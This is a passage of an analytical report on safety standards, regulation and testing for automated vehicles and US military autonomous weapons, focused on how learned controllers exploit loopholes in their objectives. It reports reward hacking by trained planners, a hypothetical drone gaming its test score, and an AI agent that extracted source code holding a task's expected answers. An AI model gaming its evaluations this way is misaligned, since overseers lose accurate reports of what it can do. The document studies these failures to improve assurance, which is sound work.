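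ISO (2022), a later document, notes that the standard "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". A check under the standard would therefore miss the problem with Pan and colleagues' larger networks, which sped up highway traffic by parking a car on the slip road, because no fault made the car stop.

That later document, ISO 21448, covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing in them has failed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes its subject as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". A functional insufficiency can be a limit on performance, such as a camera's short range, or an inadequate specification. One of the standard's examples is a cruise control that follows too closely because nobody fully specified the following distance.

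Several accidents described earlier are of the kind this standard addresses. Uber's software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, a gap in its specification. The standard also covers remote assistance, so it would apply to the wrong answer from remote assistance that sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

A reward for average speed that ignores a stranded car can also naturally be read as an inadequate specification. The standard lists unexpected behaviour by a decision-making algorithm among the causes of danger, and notes that such causes are relevant to machine learning. It requires developers to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour, and to evaluate known scenarios and ones they have not yet identified.

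A safety assessment could still miss a loophole, because engineers usually look for triggering conditions in the outside world, such as low sun or an unusual road sign. In the merging task, the traffic was ordinary but the size of the neural network changed.

Acceptance criteria are another weak point. ISO's examples include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a test run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour. A car that never moves would probably meet both, unless its developers also required it to make progress.

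### Standards for AI and for the whole driving system

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends the two older standards to AI components. It addresses "the risk of undesired safety-related behaviour at the vehicle level" arising from inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI. It covers training data, testing, monitoring and retraining, but leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. It also applies to some systems that ISO 21448 excludes, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its own performance.

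Its chapter on deriving safety requirements has a section on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, but none on reinforcement learning. Engineers can set a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector and test it on labelled images. A planner trained on rewards has no such labels, so an equivalent requirement would have to state which trips must score higher than others, as Knox and colleagues' checks do. The planned aviation standard ED-324 appears to have a similar gap.

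One annex may help, as it gives an example of STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands instead of broken parts. Analysts using STPA ask what happens if the controller gives a command at the wrong time or fails to give one that is needed. For a merging car, an obvious entry would be "the car does not move off when there is a safe gap", whatever the reason.

ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, covers complete systems that drive without constant human supervision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) describes it as guidance for "achieving and demonstrating safety" during design, testing and operation. The standard applies to Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must handle their own failures within their operational design domain. Developers must set a limit on acceptable risk and show that the system stays within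 it.

The examples in ISO/TS 5083 include a numerical limit on risk and a way to validate a system by computing its collision rate. If developers adjust a planner until the computed rate meets the limit, the rate becomes a training target, much as the NAVSIM score did. The rate then needs to be checked against scenarios and measures that were not used in the tuning.

The document exempts any system that was already operating or under development when it came out, which presumably includes most of today's robotaxis. ISO has already marked it for revision, along with ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800.

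UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, is organised around a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists many hazards and questions, and developers must address each one that applies or justify leaving it out. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements that show when a claim in the safety case turns out to be false. It does not prescribe a particular road test or a pass mark.

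A developer could claim in the safety case that the planner never gains by breaking traffic law, and an assessor could then ask for the reward function and the evidence for that claim. If the safety case contains no claim about incentives, it may describe thorough tests of a badly chosen objective.

### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum added identical requirements to two international agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the first agreement, which dates from 1958, voted, and all of them supported the rules. Once one of these countries has approved a vehicle, a company can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to that agreement, but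 they were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

Under the 1958 agreement the rules are UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers must:

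- run a safety management system that outsiders audit
- show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
- show that their simulators and other test environments are credible
- fit a data recorder, and report on performance after deployment

In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley called the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft and said that the draft set no single numerical pass mark.

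The requirement for credible simulators is useful but limited when the planner trained in the same simulator and may have exploited its errors. A simulator that closely matches recorded drives can still be wrong about manoeuvres that no recorded driver attempted.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The secretary of the working party that drafted it told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. WAM reported that it would do so in about a month, but the January date fits the six months or so that the 1958 agreement gives its members to object. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft in the spring, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, supports the rules,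 but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* cautions that they are a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to write safety principles under which automated vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or fall asleep at the wheel. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and hiding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. Much of the act depends on further regulations. Under the government's published timetable, permits for pilot passenger services would be available from spring 2026, and the act would be fully implemented in the second half of 2027.

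The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to unconventional designs, including automated vehicles. A car could meet all 81 standards while its planner exploited a loophole. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, as it did with Waymo, and order a recall if it finds a defect, though Waymo filed its recalls voluntarily.

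In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for comments on the draft UN rules, partly to inform possible domestic rules. By voting for the UN rules in June, the United States agreed to consider putting them into national law, but it does not have to adopt them. China plans a national regulation based on the global text with more detailed requirements, according to its representative in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

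### How many miles are enough?

All these rules require evidence that a car is safe, but engineers disagree about what that evidence should be. The most obvious way to get it is to drive the car a long way and count the crashes.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far. If the true death rate is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−Fn). To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than F, that chance must be at most 5 percent, so

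n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

The American rate in their calculation was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years. The distance is much shorter for more common events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
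| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail the test for deaths, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference.

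Waymo alone has now driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, though distances like these looked out of reach in 2016. The harder problem is that the software keeps changing. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in late 2025, one version would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Three months without a death at that pace would rule out only death rates above about 11.5 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

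Miles driven with earlier versions are still some evidence about the current version's safety, since an update may leave most of the system unchanged. But there is no agreed way to calculate how much weight to give them, and a single update can have large effects, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

Companies can get results sooner by counting injuries instead of deaths, since a fleet the size of Waymo's drives the required 3.9 million miles in about two weeks. This makes the injury rate a proxy for the death rate, which is reasonable if the two fall together. But a car might avoid many minor collisions at junctions and still make a rare, fatal mistake on a freeway.

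### Tesla's fleet statistics

Tesla relies more on mileage than the other companies discussed here. In its 2016 "Master Plan, Part Deux", Elon Musk predicted that worldwide regulatory approval would take around six billion miles. Tesla regularly publishes the distance its cars travel per crash with driver assistance on, alongside the American average.

Because this kind of evidence comes from outcomes on public roads, it can reveal dangers that no engineer listed, including loopholes. Tesla counts crashes in which the system switched off up to five seconds before impact, so the system can't improve the figures by handing control to the driver just before a crash.

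The comparison with the average driver is much weaker. People supervise most of these miles and can correct the car's mistakes, so the figures describe the person and the system together. The cars are also newer than average, and people may use the system mainly on easier roads. Suppose everyone has 0.5 crashes per million miles on freeways and 2 on other roads, with or without assistance. If 90 percent of assisted miles and 30 percent of unassisted miles are on freeways, the overall rates are 0.65 and 1.55 crashes per million miles. The assisted rate is 58 percent lower only because more of those miles are on freeways.

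A fair comparison would match road type, car age and crash severity, and would use miles driven without human supervision. Even then, counting crashes can reveal a dangerous loophole only after it has hurt someone.

### Mobileye's formula for a safe gap

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, wants formal rules instead. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set a target of at most one death per billion hours of driving. They estimated that proving by road testing that a car meets this target would take about 30 billion miles. They also argued that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again, because other road users react to what the car does.

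The proposed *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) model turns common-sense rules of careful driving into mathematics. A car must keep a safe distance from the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, and must be cautious where its view is blocked. It must not take its right of way if that would cause a crash, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule for following distance considers the worst case within stated limits. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating for its whole response time and then brakes more gently. The safe gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

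d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at b_r or harder, and the front car at no more than b_f. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

The table compares two assumptions about the rear car's brakes. In both cases, the two cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s².

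| Distance | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, during the response time | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car, while braking from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Front car, while braking from 20 m/s | 25 m | 25 m |
| Safe gap | 40.4 m | 22 m |

The mathematics is valid in both columns, but the guarantee holds only if the assumed values are true. Suppose a company assumes its car can brake at 6 m/s², so the car follows 22 metres behind the one in front. On a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h) after the front car has stopped.

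Companies also have a reason to choose optimistic values. Other drivers cut into long gaps, and passengers dislike timid driving. If the planner's objective rewards progress, training may push the car towards the shortest gap the formula allows, which leaves little margin if a value is wrong.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists what a safety model must assume about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but it doesn't set the numbers. One company could assume that the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and another that it brakes at 6 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the first company's cars would need a gap of 40 metres and the second's 32 metres. A regulator could remove this difference by setting values for different roads and weather, though cautious values would slow traffic.

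RSS also depends on accurate perception, since a car can't keep a safe distance from something it hasn't detected. Mobileye therefore uses two separate perception systems, one based on cameras and the other on radar and lidar. If each made a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail together only about once in a billion hours. That would make testing far easier. But heavy rain or an unusual object could make both fail at once, so multiplying the two rates could greatly underestimate how often this happens.

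Some bad driving also satisfies the RSS rules. A car could pass a stopped school bus slowly enough to brake for any child who appeared, and so satisfy RSS while breaking the law. RSS limits what a planner may do but doesn't correct the planner's objective. It can block a dangerous manoeuvre however well that manoeuvre scores, which is an advantage over adding another penalty to the reward function.

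### Waymo's safety case and Koopman's process

Waymo combines several kinds of evidence, including the crash record, in a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues at the company, sets the goal as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase the ISO standards and UN rules also use. The argument covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Waymo tests each against its own criteria before it approves a release, and continues to check the results on the road.

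Judging safety by many criteria makes loopholes harder to exploit than judging it by one. The main objection to Waymo's approach is that the company chooses the criteria, collects the evidence and decides whether the evidence is good enough. Waymo publishes its methods and much of its crash data, but outsiders cannot check the whole safety argument.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the original drafting of UL 4600, also favours safety cases but puts more weight on the process behind them. He argues that a car can be safer than the average human driver and still be unacceptable, for example if it drives negligently in some situations or shifts risk onto pedestrians. He wants independent assessors, a strong safety culture and a company that treats each false claim in its safety case as a warning, even if nobody was hurt. On this view, a company should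 act as soon as one of its cars illegally passes a school bus, rather than wait for a statistically significant number of injuries.

A car can be unsafe even if its developers followed a good process, and a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved took 30 years of successful flying as proof that the aircraft was safe instead of doing the required analysis.

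Supporters of statistics can fairly reply that an argument on paper must eventually be tested against reality. Koopman and Waymo both accept this, and UL 4600 and the UN rules require monitoring after deployment. The disagreement is about what a company must show before its cars have driven enough miles. The mileage calculation shows that waiting for statistics on deaths is impractical for every release, so regulators have to rely on some combination of argument, testing and formal limits, which is the approach the UN rules take.

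How well a safety case guards against exploited objectives will depend on the people who review it. An approval authority can read a list of tests without knowing what the planner was trained to maximise. The published summaries of the UN rules include no specific requirement for manufacturers to disclose a reward function, although an auditor could ask for one.

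## How the US military reviews and tests autonomous weapons

The US military approves its own weapons, whereas carmakers seeking approval under the new UN rules will face outside auditors. For autonomous weapons, the military follows Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can step in and stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. For example, a missile sent against four particular tanks at a crossroads is semi-autonomous. A drone that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is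 autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group.

These definitions depend on what a weapon does, not how engineers built it, so they cover weapons that use hand-written rules as well as those that use learned controllers.

### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before *fielding* (making it available for operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

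Many systems don't need this review, and some fall outside the directive altogether:

| System | Senior review | Directive's testing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | No | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | No | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles against enemy equipment | No | Yes |
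| Autonomous weapon that acts on equipment without lethal or kinetic force | No | Yes |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | No | No |
| Mines and unarmed drones | No | No |

Exempting supervised defences from senior review is reasonable because an incoming missile leaves little time to respond and has nobody aboard. But the exemption covers weapons much like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 after mistaking them for missiles. Senior reviewers might not have noticed that Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad, but a review would have been another chance to catch the problem.

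The exemption for cyber weapons is more relevant to loophole exploitation. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were autonomous software roughly similar to such weapons. A military version would be exempt from the directive's senior review and tests, though other policies might apply.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive doesn't specify whether retraining a neural network is such a change. Developers could reasonably argue that it isn't, because the algorithm stays the same and only the weights change. In the merging experiment by Pan and colleagues, however, switching to a larger network was enough to make the car stop instead of merging.

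The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but as written, the waiver does not cover the separate testing rules. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic lists the waiver among the directive's loopholes and complains that there is little transparency.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires the designers of every weapon it covers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision did not add a definition, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change".

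The policy does not require a human to approve each attack, although people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed this out before the revision. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the policy.

A vague standard has some merit, because no fixed level of control would suit both a gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a strike that a staff has planned for days. Commanders can exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The weapon must then finish its attack within limits consistent with their intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from an operator.

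But commanders who decide in advance have to rely on what they learned from the weapon's tests. If the weapon got its results by exploiting the scoring, even a careful commander may send it somewhere it should not go.

### What the tests have to cover

All weapons under the directive, including those exempt from senior review, must go through verification, validation and realistic testing. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. They must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which is the closest the directive comes to mentioning loopholes.

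Testing continues after fielding. Developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also monitor the weapon for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Before fielding, they must show that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The Department of Defense also anticipated that a weapon could avoid hitting the wrong target by never firing, much as the driving rewards favoured staying parked. The directive therefore defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

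Some of the testing rules seem to be written for conventional software. Developers must look for new *operating states*, such as a new search mode, and for changes in how the weapon moves between states. This works well when engineers have listed the states. But a retrained network could choose quite different targets while the weapon stayed in the same "attack" state, and a list of states would not show the change.

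### Would the tests catch an exploited score?

Suppose a drone must hit at least 90 percent of the targets it engages. A trial has 100 enemy vehicles, of which 60 are easy targets and 40 are hard. The drone hits easy targets 95 percent of the time and hard ones half the time. A miss wastes a munition but harms nobody. If the drone attacks all 100, it hits 57 easy targets and 20 hard ones, or 77 percent, and fails.

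Now suppose training has taught the drone to refer every hard target to its operator. It passes the test by hitting 57 of 60 vehicles, or 95 percent. Asking for help also looks like the caution the directive requires. In combat, an enemy who jams the radio link would leave the drone useless against 40 percent of its targets. This is a loophole by Knox and colleagues' test, because the drone's behaviour scores higher (95) than the behaviour the designers wanted (77).

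Testing under the directive would probably reveal this problem. Testers have to consider what an adaptive enemy might do, and jamming is an obvious tactic. Testing the drone under jamming would show how often it depends on its operator.

A loophole in the simulator is harder to catch, because the directive encourages simulation but does not require testers to use a different simulator from the one used in training. Live trials would help, but they are expensive and few, as with the X-62A's 21 test flights.

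Software agents could also attack the test itself. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted source code containing the expected answers to a task. The directive requires cyber testing to check whether the weapon can withstand an enemy's attack, but it doesn't require testers to check whether the weapon's own software can reach the scoring system.

The directive defines failure to include any inability to perform as intended, so an exploited loophole would count as one. Testers therefore have the authority to look for loopholes, but the directive does not specifically require them to find out what the system was trained to maximise, compare the return from intended behaviour with the return from actual behaviour, or withhold some measures from the developers. It does call for technology that the relevant personnel can audit, and a tester could use that provision to ask for the reward function.

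The directive also gives uneven instructions on requirements. The under secretary for research and engineering is to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. For the AI parts, officials are to turn the department's ethical principles into testable requirements. Those principles are broad, such as that AI should be "reliable" and "governable", so the requirements depend heavily on how the office responsible for writing them interprets the principles.

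### What the auditors found

That office is short of staff. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon carries out its responsible AI policy. The review describes six tenets, or priority areas, that the department adopted in 2021, and 64 tasks it set in 2022 to put them into practice. In April 2026, 29 of the tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

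The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. They were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

GAO surveyed officials about ten AI projects, which included software for recognising targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

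- Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four reported that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Finding risks is part of a developer's job, so the first result is not necessarily bad news. The four officials who reported no risks may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard. The third result is more troubling because some loopholes appear only in conditions that developers did not test.

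ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about ten selected projects, so the results can't be generalized to its other AI projects. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and the survey covered less than 3 percent of them. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

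Officials involved in the projects gave the answers, and some projects were at an early stage. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the second result as *no* requirements matching the tenets. For a new project, that could mean that nobody had written the requirements yet. Some of the ten projects were not weapons, so the survey does not measure compliance with Directive 3000.09.

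Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction. They have more force for autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 requires the senior reviewers to check for consistency with the department's plan for responsible AI. If that plan is half finished, the reviewers have less to check against.

GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. That was only eight days after the review came out, so we can infer little from the delay.

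### A smaller test office and a faster schedule

Directive 3000.09 also gives a role to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46 people, and ended its use of contractors, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The armed services still run most of the tests themselves, but fewer independent reviewers check them.

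The services have testing problems of their own. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes an earlier GAO report, for which auditors visited the main test organisations of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Air Force officials had trouble promptly getting data for the T-7A, a new training aircraft, and security rules made it hard to transfer large files. Testers of a learned controller would probably need even more data, including training records, the simulator and several versions of the network.

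In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI first" force and sets new deadlines for development. It directs the department to use AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and to measure how new AI affects missions. Measuring the effect on missions is better than counting the systems the department has bought, but developers could exploit the measure if success is poorly defined.

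General-purpose models have spread fastest. The Pentagon opened a service called GenAI.mil to its staff in December 2025, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The increase matches the headline figure in Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, and the June total is about 43 percent of the department's workforce. The number of users is a poor guide to the quality of the models' answers.

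Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover a model that drafts reports. It might not cover one that recommends targets to military staff either, unless the model is part of a weapon system. Even then, the weapon can count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets are chosen. An operator who approves nearly every recommendation might meet that definition while exercising little judgement.

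Michael said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Michael is one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development. Since August 2025 he has also overseen the Pentagon's chief AI office, which promotes AI across the department and includes the responsible-AI division.

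On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial capability. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The directive applies to the whole department, so the new command would have to follow it unless someone changes it.

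The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy equipment that costs more than the weapons used against it. This is a sensible aim when cheap drones face expensive missiles. It would be a poor training objective, because a drone could score higher by attacking an expensive radar that no longer works than by attacking a cheap truck carrying ammunition.

### Moving first and moving carefully

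Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech, saying that military AI is a race and that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An enemy who fields large numbers of autonomous weapons first could overwhelm a force that is still testing its own. Weapons in service also produce evidence that no trial can. They may need frequent changes as the enemy adapts, and a long approval process could leave soldiers with drones that the enemy has already learned to fool.

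The case for review is that a faulty weapon helps the enemy. It can kill friendly troops or civilians, and soldiers who stop trusting it may stop using it. An enemy who finds a loophole in software shared by thousands of drones can exploit it repeatedly. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in September 2026 that the Pentagon seemed to be putting adoption ahead of effective governance.

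Which side is right depends on how many lives a review would save and how many would be lost during the delay. Suppose a three-month review has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people. On average, it saves 20 lives. If the weapon would save 10 lives a month in a war already under way, 30 lives would be lost during the review, and the military should field the weapon without waiting. In peacetime, the delay leads to deaths only if war starts before the weapon is ready. If there is a 2 percent chance of losing those 30 lives, the expected loss is 0.6 lives, far less than the 20 saved.

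These numbers are invented, and they leave out deterrence. An enemy might attack because the weapon isn't ready, which would make delay in peacetime more harmful. Even so, the directive already allows a waiver for urgent need, so an ongoing war does not justify weaker reviews in general.

Cutting reviewers may not save time either. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the council's long break. Testing for loopholes usually makes AI both more responsible and more effective. For example, a drone that passes its trials by referring every hard target to an operator performs poorly and is hard to supervise. Some safeguards do take time or reduce performance, so Owen Daniels of Georgetown University went too far when he told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations.

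### Britain and the UN talks

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a policy in November 2024, JSP 936, that covers AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects must assess ethical risks as they develop. Unlike the American directive, which is based on autonomy in weapons, JSP 936 covers software that advises military staff without being part of a weapon. However, the American directive would cover an autonomous weapon that runs on hand-written rules, which a policy on AI might miss. Neither policy guarantees that anyone will examine a system's training objective.

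International rules are further off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

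Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to win enough support, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

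The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

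Autonomous weapons are already subject to the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. The Red Cross wants the instrument to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

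A ban on unpredictable weapons could cover a controller that exploits loopholes in its objective, but states would need to agree on how to measure predictability. A weapon may behave predictably in every trial only because it was trained to fit those trials. Governments would also have to share enough about their tests to make the ban credible, even though they have reasons to keep their weapons' faults secret.

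## What a safety argument for an optimised controller has to cover

Under UL 4600, a developer could write a long safety case without claiming anything about what its planner gains by driving badly. The accidents and experiments described earlier suggest seven claims that an argument for an optimised controller needs:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The objective ranks outcomes as people do | Returns for pairs of outcomes, such as crashing and staying parked | Covers only the outcomes someone thought to compare |
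| The controller does well on measures that training never used | Direct measures of, for example, wrong-way driving | Developers who see the results may start tuning to them |
| It still does well when conditions change | Tests with another simulator, steering controller or network size | No list of changes is complete |
| Someone has searched for bad behaviour that scores well | A record of the methods, the effort and the findings | Finding nothing may mean the search was poor |
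| An independent component limits what the controller can do | Proofs or exhaustive tests of a simple monitor | Enforces only the limits someone wrote down |
| Every retraining reopens the argument | A rule for which evidence expires after which change | Developers save money by calling a change minor |
| Field data can overturn the argument | Events, chosen in advance, that would suspend operation | The first such event may be a death |

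Searching for bad behaviour is itself a kind of optimisation, because the searcher looks for behaviour that scores well on the objective and badly on a separate measure. Researchers did this by hand when they built wrong-way paths whose NAVSIM scores did not drop.

People who test software agents have the same problem. NIST says that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recurring flaws, drawn from past incidents, for auditing AI agent benchmarks. The eight checks by Knox and colleagues are probably the closest equivalent for driving rewards.

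Some evidence remains valid after developers retrain the controller. An unchanged reward function still ranks outcomes the same way, and a proof about an unchanged monitor still holds. But developers must repeat the controller tests and the search for loopholes.

### The AMLAS method

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a process for building a safety case around a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages:

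1. **Scoping.** Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements.** Turn them into something engineers can measure on the model.
3. **Data.** Specify and collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and test it internally.
5. **Verification.** Test it against the requirements with separate data.
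6. **Deployment.** Install it in the system and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template that links claims to evidence and states the assumptions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence. If a stage fails, developers may have to return to an earlier one.

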